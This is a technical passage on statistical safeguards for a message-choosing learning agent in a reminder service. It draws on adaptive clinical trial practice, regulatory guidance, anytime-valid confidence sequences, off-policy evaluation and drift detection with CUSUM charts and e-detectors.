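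Trials also set a minimum probability of assignment for each treatment still under test, such as 10%. With a minimum like this, the agent keeps collecting results on a message that had bad luck early on. The standard message needs a minimum as well. Otherwise, once the short message looks clearly better, Thompson sampling would send almost nothing else, and reviewers would have no current figures to compare it with. Continuing to send 50 standard messages a day prevents this, and loses five replies a day if the short message has a reply rate of 60%. Comparing messages sent on the same days also protects against time trends, which a later section covers. The minimum for a message ends when a stopping rule drops that message, because the minimum is meant only for messages still under test.

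Before the first patient joins an adaptive trial, the investigators write down how the allocation of patients to treatments will respond to results, and they usually simulate the trial thousands of times to estimate its error rates. For an agent, this means fixing the learning algorithm, its settings and the reward in advance, as well as the stopping boundaries. The plan allows the agent to change its policy through that fixed algorithm. But if a developer doubles the learning rate because this week's results look promising, the plan has changed and the error rates calculated beforehand no longer apply.

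Trials with serious outcomes usually have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who don't run the trial and have no stake in its result. The committee sees how the treatments compare, which the investigators don't, and recommends whether to continue. It doesn't have to recommend stopping when a boundary is crossed. It also weighs side effects, the quality of the data and news from other trials, and may recommend stopping before any boundary is crossed.

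The reminder service doesn't need a formal committee for a change of wording, but two people who neither wrote the message nor built the agent should see the reply rates and apply the stopping rule. The message's author should not see the rates between tests, because someone who knows that a message is doing badly may change other things to rescue it. Anyone who handles complaints should be able to reach the two reviewers directly.

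### What regulators ask for

In its 2019 guidance *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks that the design control the chance of a wrong conclusion and produce reliable estimates of the treatment's effect, that the sponsor specify the details before the trial starts, and that the trial keep its integrity while it runs. The last point mainly means that only people independent of the trial's conduct see comparative results before the end. The FDA accepts response-adaptive randomisation if the analysis takes the design into account, and notes that this method works best when outcomes arrive quickly.

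People can also infer results from the changes themselves. If a sponsor announces that a trial needs 300 more patients, an investigator may work out that the treatment is doing less well than hoped. GMP Compliance's *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* relays the FDA's suggestion that sponsors tell the hospitals only that enrolment has not reached its target, without giving the new number. In the reminder service, anyone who sees the agent sending more short messages each week can draw a similar conclusion, so the allocation figures need as much protection as the reply rates.

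A second guideline, E20, is meant to align the rules internationally. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. Work on it began with a concept paper in November 2019 (Petavy and Rantell, 2025). The draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (ICH, 2025), accepts that adaptive designs could speed up drug development and use resources better without lowering scientific standards. It focuses on trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, and its principles are close to the FDA's.

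The evidence points to E20 still being a draft, though the record is not complete.

- ICH endorsed the text for public consultation on 25 June 2025.
- FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) published it in September 2025 as a draft marked "Not for implementation".
- For the ICH assembly of June 2026, Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists one guideline as adopted in final form, an annex on good clinical practice.
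- A later notice on the page of GMP Publishing's *ICH* (2025) reports that the assembly of November 2026 adopted a guideline on stability testing "among other things". It does not mention E20, which leaves a small possibility that E20 was one of the others.

*ICH E20 "Adaptive Designs For Clinical Trials" and FDA Guidance* (2025) points out that existing regional guidance continues to apply until ICH adopts a final version of E20. Both the FDA's guidance and its version of the draft contain recommendations rather than binding rules, but a company that ignores them risks having its trial rejected.

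Under the draft ICH E20 guideline, sponsors should justify their choice of an adaptive design. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies and European industry groups were broadly positive in the consultation but objected to this point, because it seems to take more effort than justifying a conventional trial. Their objection is fair if the two designs are equally hard to interpret, but the ECMO trials suggest that they aren't always. According to EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs*, commenters also wanted more on newer designs, including platform trials, in which treatments can join and leave while the trial continues. Platform trials are the closest medical equivalent to an agent that keeps receiving new messages to try.

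### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

A trial's 5% error rate covers one question, and the investigators stop testing once the last result is in. The reminder service, however, may test new messages for as long as it exists. At 20 trial reminders a day, it can test about seven messages a year with the full 1,000 reminders each. If none of them is better than the standard message, each still has up to a 2.5% chance of crossing the benefit boundary. The chance of at least one false success can therefore reach about 16% in the first year and 60% over five years.

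How much this matters depends on the harm a false success would do. Adopting a message exactly as good as the old one loses no replies, and a clearly worse message has far less than a 2.5% chance of crossing the success boundary. The risk is greater when adopting a message is expensive, or when people treat each success as proof of a general principle, such as that short messages work better. An owner who needs a firm limit on the overall chance of a false success can allow each new message a smaller chance, such as 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, but later messages then need more and more evidence.

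A trial also compares only a few treatments, whereas an agent that chooses among ten texts, five groups of recipients and four times of day has 200 combinations. With 20 exploratory messages a day, each combination would get one message every ten days, and its first test would come after more than five years, so stopping rules for single actions are useless at that scale. The owner can instead randomly assign recipients to the agent's whole policy or the baseline and compare the results. But the policy changes between tests even if it is updated only at reviews, so a good result may apply to a version that is no longer running.

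The reminder service should therefore test one message at a time, with five tests over 1,000 reminders and alpha spending if the timing of reviews changes. When a message crosses the benefit boundary, it becomes the new baseline, and the next candidate starts with the full set of boundaries. The result that led to adoption doesn't show that the message will keep working, because the boundaries were calculated only for the decision to adopt it. After adoption, the service compares the message with the 50 old standard messages sent each day.

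## Checking results at any time from data the agent chose

The boundaries for planned tests are valid only if the results don't influence when people look. In practice, someone may check the results because recipients have phoned to complain. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

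A learning agent decides who gets which message, so its records contain more of the messages and people it favoured. The service needs to correct for this as well as for unlimited looks at the results, because neither correction covers both problems.

### A bet against the short message

Suppose someone claims that the short message is safe, meaning it gets a reply at least half the time. A skeptic starts with one dollar and bets against the claim. Before each reminder, she stakes 10% of her money at even odds that nobody will reply. Silence multiplies her money by 1.1 and a reply multiplies it by 0.9. If the claim is true, she can't expect to gain, because the average factor is 1 at a reply rate of 50% and lower at higher rates.

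After 400 reminders with 168 replies, a rate of 42%, she has 0.9¹⁶⁸ × 1.1²³², or about $82. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often luck alone could do this:

P(her money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the threshold is $20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the claim is true and she has more than a 5% chance of reaching $20 at some point. If she left as soon as she had $20, she would leave with more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average. That is more than the $1 she started with, which is impossible because no plan for when to leave can make such a game profitable on average.

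The 5% applies to all moments combined, so it doesn't matter why somebody looks or stops. If the replies came in evenly at 42%, her money would pass $20 after about 272 reminders, on the 14th day of trials. She could also stop at $8 for any reason, and a colleague could resume the bet a month later with the same $8.

The skeptic must choose each stake before she knows the outcome. Because outcomes arrive a day late, she has to choose a whole day's stakes before seeing any of that day's results. The size of the stakes doesn't affect the 5% limit, but it greatly affects how quickly evidence builds up.

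| Stake on each reminder | Money after 168 replies from 400 |
|---|---|
| 1% | $1.86 |
| 10% | $82 |
| 16% | $171 |
| 50% | Less than a millionth of a cent |

The best fixed stake for a true rate of 42% is 16%, but she would have to know the rate to choose it. In practice she can adjust her stakes as results come in. She should never stake everything, because a single losing reply would leave her with nothing and no later evidence could change that.

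The skeptic's money is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative. If the hypothesis is true, an e-process has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when anyone stops. The hypothesis here includes every reply rate from 50% upwards, and the same bet works against all of them. For some hypotheses, no single bet works against every possibility, so the skeptic plays a separate game against each one, and the e-process is the smallest amount she holds in any of those games.

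### From bets to a confidence sequence

The skeptic can also bet against other reply rates, each time at odds that would be fair if the claimed rate were true. With stakes of similar size, she would have about $37 from betting against 49% but only $1.50 from betting against 45%. A rate is still plausible if she has never reached the threshold by betting against it. If she bets half her money that the true rate is lower than claimed and half that it is higher, the plausible rates after 400 reminders run from 35% to 49%.

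Recalculating this range after every outcome produces a confidence sequence. Its intervals Cₜ satisfy

P(the true rate lies in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − α

An ordinary 95% interval promises this only for a single t that people chose beforehand.

With fixed stakes, the range never becomes narrower than about 2.5 points either way. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe ways around this. Their normal mixture spreads the skeptic's money over many stake sizes. For yes-or-no outcomes, its half-width after n results is

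√((V + ρ) × ln((V + ρ)/(α²ρ)))/n

where V is n/4 and ρ sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest. To tune a 95% interval for 400 results, ρ should be about 12.

The same paper has another formula, the stitched bound, which joins straight-line limits for successive periods into a curve. For general outcomes its constant is 1.7, but the noise in yes-or-no outcomes is small enough to halve it:

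0.85 × √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α))/n)

For 400 results and an α of 5%, this is 0.85 × √((1.90 + 3.84)/400), or 10.2 percentage points. The table compares the methods for 168 replies out of 400.

| Method | Plausible reply rates | When people may look |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval | 37.2% to 46.8% | Once, at a planned number of results |
| Pocock's boundary | 36.0% to 48.0% | At five planned tests |
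| Normal mixture tuned for 400 | 34.4% to 49.6% | At any time |
| Stitched bound | 31.8% to 52.2% | At any time |

Under the stitched bound, 50% is still plausible, so the data don't yet justify stopping. Under the normal mixture bound they do, but only just, because 170 replies instead of 168 would have left 50% in the range. Both bounds are valid, but the stitched bound is looser than necessary, and Howard and colleagues advise against it unless a simple formula is vital.

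The service has to choose the method and its tuning before anyone sees the results, because picking whichever interval gives the desired answer would raise the error rate. The tuning needn't be exact. A mixture tuned for 1,000 results would give a half-width of 7.8 points after 400 results, compared with 7.6, but one tuned for 10,000 would give 12.6, which is too wide to exclude 50%.

If the rate stayed at 42%, the tuned mixture would exclude 50% on day 18 of the trials, and the stitched bound would exclude it on day 33. Sending 20 short messages a day for the extra 15 days would lose about 24 replies. The choice between the two methods would matter much more if everyone were getting the short message.

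Allowing checks at any time makes the tuned mixture about 55% wider than an ordinary interval, so the service needs about 2.4 times as many results for the same precision. Howard and colleagues show that another of their bounds stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval across a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes.

A tighter confidence sequence could also let the agent explore more within its budget. The intervals in Conservative UCB are already valid at every step, but after 400 trials their half-width is about 16 points. The tuned mixture would give a higher lower bound from the same results, which would allow the agent more trials.

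### Free looking with a deadline

Part of the extra width comes from keeping the interval valid at sample sizes that nobody will reach. The reminder service tests each message on 1,000 people, but a confidence sequence would still be valid at a million. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) narrows the interval by limiting the sample sizes at which it is valid. People may check the results as often as they like between a starting sample size and a fixed multiple of it, but the guarantee doesn't hold beyond that multiple.

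If the service allowed checks at any point between the 200th and the 1,000th result, the interval's half-width at the 400th would be about 6.8 points. This interval is the continuous equivalent of Pocock's boundary. The equivalent of the O'Brien–Fleming boundary is wider for most of the window but narrower at the end.

The guarantee is approximate and improves as the starting sample grows. This is also true of the method in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), which has no deadline and covers some problems where exact intervals aren't possible. An owner who wants a guarantee that holds from the first reminder should keep the exact mixture.

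Reviewers can combine planned tests with checks at any time, but using both raises the chance of wrongly dropping a message that is as good as the standard one. Pocock's boundary, used for the planned tests, and a two-sided 95% confidence sequence, used for the other checks, each have about a 2.5% chance of this error. If either can stop the message, the total chance of a wrong stop is at most about 5%.

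### Averages from choices the agent made

An agent's choices can distort an average even when all recipients are alike. The agent in the first section that never explored had a 26% chance of giving up, after ten trials, on a message whose true rate was 55%. When the agent gives up, the recorded rate is about 35% on average. When it keeps sending the message, the recorded rate approaches 55%. The recorded rates of many such agents would average about 50%, five points too low.

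A confidence sequence remains valid here. Howard and colleagues prove that its guarantee holds at any random time, including when an agent stops sending a message. But it does not correct for the agent's choice of who gets the message.

Suppose reviewers have raised the cap, and the agent has learned that the short message works better on people who usually reply. Half of the 1,000 daily recipients belong to this group. If sent the short message, 70% of this group and 30% of the others would reply. The agent sends the short message to a regular replier with probability 0.9 and to anyone else with probability 0.1.

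On an average day, 450 regular repliers get the short message and 315 reply, while 50 of the others get it and 15 reply. The recorded rate is 330 out of 500, or 66%. But if everyone got the short message, the rate would be 50%.

Importance weighting corrects this by dividing each outcome by the agent's probability of choosing the action it took. Each reply from a regular replier counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11 replies, and each reply from the others counts as 1/0.1, or 10. The total is 315/0.9 + 15/0.1 = 500 replies for 1,000 people, which is the correct 50%.

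More generally, the weight is

w = π(a|x)/h(a|x)

where h(a|x) is the probability that the current policy chose action a in situation x, and π(a|x) is the probability that the policy under evaluation would have chosen it. The average of w times the reward estimates what the new policy would have earned. This is the simplest form of off-policy evaluation.

The estimate is right on average but becomes unstable when the probabilities are small. The next table keeps the probability for regular repliers at 0.9 and varies it for everyone else.

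| Probability for the others | Short messages they get a day | Weight of each reply | Standard deviation of one day's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 2 | 2 points |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 4 points |
| 0.01 | 5 | 100 | 12 points |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 39 points |

In the last row, on about 60% of days nobody in this group gets the short message, and the estimate is around 35%. A single reply raises it by 100 percentage points, to an impossible 135%. Averaging over many days eventually brings the estimate close to 50%, but a single day's estimate is useless.

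The method doesn't work when an action has no chance of being chosen. Agents that always choose the action with the highest upper confidence bound give every other action a probability of zero, so their records can't show what a different policy would have earned. Choosing a fixed share of actions at random avoids this, as does Thompson sampling, although its probabilities can be hard to calculate.

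The service must also record each message's probability of being sent after all limits are applied. Suppose Thompson sampling would send the short message 19% of the time, but the cap allows it for only 20 of the 1,000 reminders. The true probability is then 2%. Dividing by 0.19 instead of 0.02 would make a 50% reply rate look like about 5%.

### Testing a new policy before it takes over

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) combines importance weights with the skeptic's bets. The method is meant for "gated deployment", in which the current policy keeps running while a candidate waits in a staging area. After each outcome, the method updates a confidence sequence for the candidate. The candidate takes over only once the data reject the hypothesis that the current policy is better.

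To test whether the candidate's average reward could be v, the skeptic makes two bets at once. Each outcome multiplies her money by

1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − v)

where r is the reward and λ₁ and λ₂ are stakes she chose from earlier data. The second bet is directly against v. The first uses the fact that the weights must average 1. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of getting the short message, so that about 200 people should get it in ten days, but by luck 220 do. The weighted number of replies will then be about 10% too high. The average weight will be 1.1 instead of 1, so the method can recognise the excess and allow for it.

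Ville's inequality again turns the gambler's winnings into intervals that hold at any time. In the practical version, she never stakes more than half of her money on one outcome. The method needs only running totals, so a busy service doesn't have to store and reprocess its whole history. Karampatziakis and colleagues reported tight intervals in their experiments and applied the method to gated deployment.

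Their guarantee assumes that the data are independent and come from the same distribution, that one fixed policy collected them, and that the weights have a known maximum. The reminder service meets the second condition only between reviews, while its policy is frozen.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removes most of these restrictions. The current policy may learn from every outcome, and nobody needs to know the largest weight in advance. The rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The agent must know the probability of each action it takes, and must give a probability above zero to every action the candidate might choose.

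An interval that doesn't rely on a known maximum weight helps when only a few weights are very large. In the paper's example, most patients get a new treatment with a probability of one in five, but a small high-risk group gets it with a probability of one in 1,000, so the weights are 5 for most people and 1,000 for a few. A worst-case interval has to be calculated as if weights of 1,000 were typical, while the width of the paper's interval depends on how much the weighted outcomes vary.

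They also use a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts from a prediction of each reward and uses the weighted outcomes only to correct the prediction errors. Bad predictions widen the interval but don't invalidate it. In the reminder example with a probability of 0.1, knowing both groups' true reply rates would reduce the standard deviation only from 4.0 to 3.4 points, because nobody can predict which individuals will reply.

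The gain was larger in the simulations, where the rewards were easy to predict. Intervals that used predictions were sometimes wider at first, but narrower once there were many results. Intervals based directly on bets were narrower than those from a simple formula. When results were checked only once, at a planned time, both types gave narrower 90% intervals than a well-known method from 2015. These comparisons all used artificial data, so they don't show how much a real service would gain.

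### What a minimum probability buys

The minimum probability borrowed from adaptive trials also limits the weights. With a minimum of 2%, no outcome can count more than 50 times. If the minimum applies to every recipient, it guarantees some data on every kind of person.

Some methods require a minimum probability of assigning each treatment. Howard and colleagues' version for comparing two treatments lets the probabilities change with earlier results, but they must stay above a known minimum, and the interval depends on that minimum. In a simulation with equal chances for both treatments and between 100 and 100,000 people, the interval was about twice as wide as an ordinary one. Waudby-Smith and colleagues don't require a minimum, but small probabilities still widen their intervals by making the weighted outcomes vary more.

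The minimum uses up exploration budget. For the reminder service, 2% of 1,000 recipients is 20 messages a day, which is the whole daily cap. If the service tested two new messages at once, each could have a minimum of only 1%, and the largest weight would double to 100. The agent would also be unable to choose who gets the trials, because any extra message to a promising group would push other recipients below the minimum.

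Small groups still produce little evidence. If 50 of the daily recipients are over 80, a 2% minimum gives this group one short message a day, and collecting 400 results would take more than a year. The service should therefore use the full 2% for one new message at a time. Even then, it will have enough data on the average recipient long before it has enough on small groups.

### Courses of several reminders

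Both off-policy methods assume that earlier actions don't alter later situations or rewards. If a message drives people away, Waudby-Smith and colleagues' interval still covers what the candidate would earn from the recipients who remain, but no longer what it would have earned if it had run from the start.

The service could handle courses of reminders by treating each person's whole course as one decision and the total number of replies, scaled between 0 and 1, as its reward. The bandit methods then apply if one person's course doesn't affect another's. But the weight of a course is the product of the weights of its steps. If the agent sends the short message with a probability of 0.1 each time, only one course in 100,000 consists of five short messages, and its weight is 100,000. Even with a probability of 0.5, the weight is 32.

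Choosing the message once per person avoids most of this. If the agent gives 10% of people the short message for the whole course, those courses have a weight of 10. The service then learns about complete courses but not about switching messages partway through. Waudby-Smith and colleagues mention a resampling method by Ramprasad and others for agents whose actions affect later situations, but its intervals are approximate and aren't designed to stay valid when people check the results at any time.

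### The average so far and the rate today

Apart from some by Howard and colleagues and Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the intervals described so far assume that a policy's average reward stays constant. In one simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the reward changed abruptly after 1,000 decisions, and the interval that assumed a constant reward no longer contained the true average. They therefore developed an interval that remains valid however the reward changes.

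Let νᵢ be the reward that the policy would be expected to earn at decision i, given everything that happened before. The interval covers

(ν₁ + ν₂ + … + νₜ)/t

With 95% probability, it contains this average at every t. It makes no promise about νₜ, the expected reward today.

Suppose everyone has received the short message for 100 days at a reply rate of 55%, and the rate then drops to 45%. After ten more days, the average is still 54.1%. It takes another 90 days to fall to 50%, and by then the service has lost 5,000 replies compared with the standard message. Narrower intervals wouldn't help, because even the exact average would hide the drop.

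The average is still useful for checking a cumulative budget, because the total number of replies lost since launch is a sum over the past. But reviewers can't use it to judge whether the message still works.

People who assume a constant rate sometimes narrow a confidence sequence by keeping only the values that lie in all its intervals so far. If the rate drifts, this overlap can become empty. One commercial testing platform treated an empty overlap as a sign of change and restarted the experiment. Howard and colleagues object that the interval then suddenly changes from very precise to almost uninformative, and that it may already have been misleading just before the restart.

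The service could instead start a new confidence sequence every Monday. When everyone gets the short message, a week produces 7,000 results, and a mixture tuned for that number has a half-width of 1.8 points. At 20 trials a day, a week produces 140 results and the half-width is 13 points, too wide to detect most faults. Each sequence also has its own 5% chance of error, so over a year up to two or three of them could miss the true rate at some point. Change detectors built from e-processes deal with this more systematically by combining bets that start at different times.

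## Detecting drift in outcomes between reviews

Drift is a change over time in the outcomes that the same actions produce. For example, a mail program might start hiding the link in a message on Monday evening, when the next planned review is on Thursday. An average over the last 100 days would barely have moved by then. The service therefore needs a monitor that responds mainly to recent results and triggers a human review when they get worse.

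### What to monitor

The reply rate is the obvious thing to monitor, but some kinds of trouble don't affect it. The reminder service should track five things.

- The reply rate of all recipients reveals faults that affect everyone, such as a broken link.
- The difference from a control group that still gets the standard message helps people tell a bad message from a bad week.
- Complaints and cancellations reveal harm that doesn't reduce replies.
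- The mix of actions, meaning which groups get which message, reveals changes in the agent's behaviour.
- The share of exploration reveals whether the agent is keeping to its cap.

The service can read the mix of actions and the share of exploration from its own records without waiting a day for outcomes. Checking the cap doesn't take any statistics, because even one message over it, such as a 21st short message when the cap is 20, means something is broken.

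Evidence about rare harms builds up slowly. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 normally complains, and a new message raises this to three in 1,000. The chart described below would need about 8,900 sends to detect the change, and by then the service would have about 27 complaints instead of nine. That delay may be acceptable for annoyance but not for injury, so a single credible report of an injury should prompt human review at once.

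Many monitoring tools also track inputs, such as recipients' ages. A change in inputs isn't always harmful. If the share of recipients over 60 rises from 30% to 50%, but people of all ages reply half the time, the overall reply rate stays the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that such benign changes should not set off an alarm, because false alarms cause delays and needless retraining.

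Their experiments also show how hard it is to judge harm by looking at inputs. They trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. The only distortion that consistently did serious damage was arguably the one that changed the digits least to the human eye. When they added fog to photographs, only the heaviest fog consistently caused a significant loss of performance. The alarm should therefore depend on outcomes wherever they are available, though input changes are still worth showing to reviewers.

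### The CUSUM chart

The control charts described earlier test each sample separately, so they often miss a small fall that lasts for days. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed what is now called the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up evidence over time.

Suppose replies normally come in at 50% and the owner wants to detect a fall to 45%. For each outcome, the chart uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that outcome at 45% divided by its probability at 50%. A reply gives 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 and silence gives 0.55/0.50 = 1.1. These are the same factors as in the skeptic's bet with a 10% stake, but the chart also lets her start again with one dollar whenever she has less than that:

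Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

Here Lₙ is the likelihood ratio of the n-th outcome, Mₙ is the chart's value after that outcome, and M₀ is 0. An example with five outcomes follows.

| Outcome | Value carried forward | Factor | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| Silence | 1.10 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Reply | 1.21 | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| Reply | 1.09 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Silence | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.10 |

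Before the chart includes the last outcome, it raises the value from 0.98 to 1. Without this step, 100 good days would push the value so close to zero that it would take about 100 bad days to recover.

The chart raises an alarm when its value reaches a threshold. The average run length is the mean number of observations before a false alarm, and a threshold of 100,000 guarantees that it is at least 100,000 sends, or 100 days. People usually plot the logarithm of the value, so that each observation adds or subtracts a fixed amount instead of multiplying by a factor. Silence adds 0.095 and a reply subtracts 0.105. On this scale, the value carried forward is never below zero, and the threshold is ln(100,000), or about 11.5.

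At a reply rate of 45%, the average step is

0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 = 0.0050

so the chart typically needs 11.5/0.0050, or about 2,300 sends. A day with 450 replies raises it by 5.0, and it crosses the threshold on the third day. The day's delay in outcomes comes on top of these 2.3 days. A normal day with 500 replies lowers the chart by 5.0 or brings it back close to zero.

Smaller falls take much longer to detect. In the next table, each size of fall has its own chart, all charts use the same threshold, and the times include one day for outcomes to arrive and one for staff to respond.

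| Fall in the reply rate | Sends before the alarm | Replies lost by the time staff respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 57,600 | about 600 |
| 2 points | 14,400 | about 330 |
| 5 points | 2,300 | about 215 |
| 10 points | 570 | about 260 |
| 50 points | 17 | about 1,000 |

Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of sends needed to detect it. With the alarm, the expected loss from a 5-point or 10-point fall stays below the owner's cap of 300 replies. The loss from a total failure still exceeds the cap because of the outcome delay and the response time.

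Each chart works best for the fall it was designed for. If the rate falls only to 48%, the chart designed for 45% still tends downwards, so it would raise an alarm mostly by chance, after about 34 days. Reviewers can check a second chart, designed for 48%, every Monday and Thursday, so that only alarms on the 45% chart need to prompt a review between those days.

### Monitoring without an exact model

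The likelihood ratio assumes a known, constant reply rate, but real rates vary from day to day even when nothing is wrong. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) extends the method to outcomes whose exact distribution is unknown.

Imagine that a new skeptic with one dollar arrives before every send and bets that replies have become less frequent. As long as the reply rate is at least 50%, none of them can expect to gain. After n sends they have brought n dollars in total, so together they can't expect to have more than n dollars. An e-detector is any non-negative measure of evidence Mₙ that satisfies this condition at every possible stopping time τ:

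expected value of M at τ ≤ expected value of τ

If the service raises an alarm when M reaches 100,000, the expected number of sends before a false alarm must be at least 100,000. This requires only that each reminder has at least a 50% chance of a reply, given everything so far. The rate can vary, and the replies can depend on one another.

The CUSUM version of the e-detector follows the richest skeptic. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up everyone's money and has the recursion

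Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

The sum is never smaller than the largest amount, so with the same threshold this version raises the alarm at least as early. Shin and colleagues recommend it when the normal distribution may vary. In the reminder example, it would detect a fall to 45% after roughly 1,100 sends instead of 2,300.

The CUSUM chart is slower because its threshold is stricter than the guarantee requires. At a constant 50% reply rate, it would go roughly 20 million sends between false alarms, or more than 50 years. The stricter threshold is useful here because exploration can use up the whole budget and lower the overall reply rate to 49%. At that rate, the Shiryaev–Roberts version would raise a false alarm about every 20 days, while CUSUM would go more than 500,000 sends between false alarms on average. The reminder service should therefore use CUSUM.

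Shin and colleagues also give an upper limit on the average delay when outcomes after the change are independent and have a constant distribution:

ln(threshold)/m + v/m² + 1

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the chart's step after the change. For the fall to 45%, the formula gives about 2,700 sends, fairly close to the simple estimate of 2,300.

An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an owner who wants an automatic alarm for both 2-point and 5-point falls can average the two charts and keep the threshold of 100,000. If one chart contributes almost nothing to the average, the other has to reach 200,000. This adds about 140 sends to the delay in detecting a 5-point fall and about 870 for a 2-point fall.

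Shin and colleagues tested the method on eight seasons of the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. They hypothesized that the team initially lost by at least one point a game on average, and looked for a change to winning by more than one. They assumed only that no game's margin would exceed 80 points. The detector, set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. This is only one example, and the reason for the team's improvement was already known, but it shows that the method can work without a good model of the data.

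### Average run length or a lifetime limit

Even with an average run length of 100 days, the first false alarm could come in the first month, though the guarantee limits the chance of that to 30%. If the service runs long enough, a false alarm will occur.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Their test compares the model's average loss since launch with its loss before launch, plus a tolerance. It raises an alarm when

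lower bound on the loss since launch > upper bound on the earlier loss + tolerance

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so people can check it after every outcome. If the average loss never exceeds the earlier loss by more than the tolerance, the chance of any alarm is at most δ, for example 5%, however long the test runs. The tolerance can match a limit the owner has already set, which for the reminder service would be one percentage point.

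The drawback is that an average since launch responds slowly to change, as in the earlier example of a message that stopped working after 100 days. Suppose the service has 10,000 earlier results for comparison and δ is 5%. If the reply rate falls to 45% on the first day of monitoring, the test needs about 2,500 results to detect the fall. If the rate falls after 100 good days, the test needs about 90 more days to detect it.

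Starting new tests as time passes avoids this problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a method that starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm as soon as any of them rejects. This gives an average run length of at least 1/δ, but no longer limits the chance of any false alarm ever occurring.

Shin and colleagues show how to start new tests while keeping the lifetime limit. Each new skeptic brings less money than the last, so that together they never bring more than one dollar. A later skeptic starts with less, so she has to win more before she can raise the alarm. With a common way of dividing the dollar and a 5% lifetime limit, a fall to 45% would take about 4,000 sends to detect if it happened after 100 days, and about 4,800 if it happened after ten years.

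A lifetime limit suits a system that runs for a fixed period, or one where a single alarm leads to a permanent and expensive withdrawal. Average run length is the better guarantee for the reminder service, because the service has no planned end and would need a new lifetime limit after every real alarm anyway. A false alarm leads to one unneeded review, which takes about two hours of staff time.

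### When nobody knows the normal rate

All these monitors need someone to specify what counts as normal. A new service may have no reliable figure for this, and its owner may not know whether to expect a rise or a fall. Saha and Ramdas (2026) developed a detector for this case in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*.

For every possible constant rate, the detector collects evidence against that rate, using tests that start at every point in the past. If the evidence against every rate reaches the threshold, no single rate fits all the data, so the rate must have changed. The guarantee on average run length is the same as before, and there is also a version with a lifetime limit.

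In one simulation, the mean of normally distributed data rose after 500 observations, and the guaranteed average run length was 1,000. The new detector took an average of 17.3 observations to detect a rise of one standard deviation, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method that repeatedly started new confidence sequences. For a rise of two standard deviations, the averages were 5.2 and 6.3. Both rises are far larger than the changes that matter to the reminder service, where a 5-point fall is a tenth of the standard deviation of a single reply.

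A detector that has to estimate the normal rate notices a drop sooner when it has more history. For a fall from 50% to 45%, a formula that Saha and Ramdas use predicts a delay of about 3,500 sends after 100 stable days and about 7,600 after 30. A chart that is given the normal rate takes 2,300 sends in both cases.

Very early changes may never be detected. Saha and Ramdas prove an upper bound on the chance that a detector with a lifetime limit ever detects a change. If the reply rate falls from 50% to 45% after only 100 sends and the lifetime limit is 5%, this chance is at most 40%, because 100 sends are too few to rule out that the rate was 45% all along. The reminder service has thousands of records of the standard message, so it should use them and save the newer method for messages without a history.

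### Late and missing outcomes

A fixed delay of one day adds a day to the time before an alarm. A variable delay can cause false alarms. Suppose half of all recipients eventually reply, but only 90% of these replies arrive within a day. The newest figures would then always show a fall from 50% to 45%, which is the change the chart is supposed to detect. The service can avoid this by counting only replies that arrive within 24 hours and using 45% as the normal rate.

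Sometimes outcomes take months to arrive, or arrive for only a few people. For example, a clinic might want to know whether its reminders lead patients to attend their appointments, but have attendance records for only some patients.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) study how to monitor a model without new outcomes. They train a second model, the error estimator, to predict how wrong the main model is on each case. Using cases with known outcomes, they set one threshold for a large actual error and another for a large predicted error. They choose the pair that finds as many large errors as possible while keeping false discoveries below 20% of the flagged cases. After release, they use a confidence sequence to track the share of cases whose predicted error exceeds its threshold, and raise an alarm when this share rises too far.

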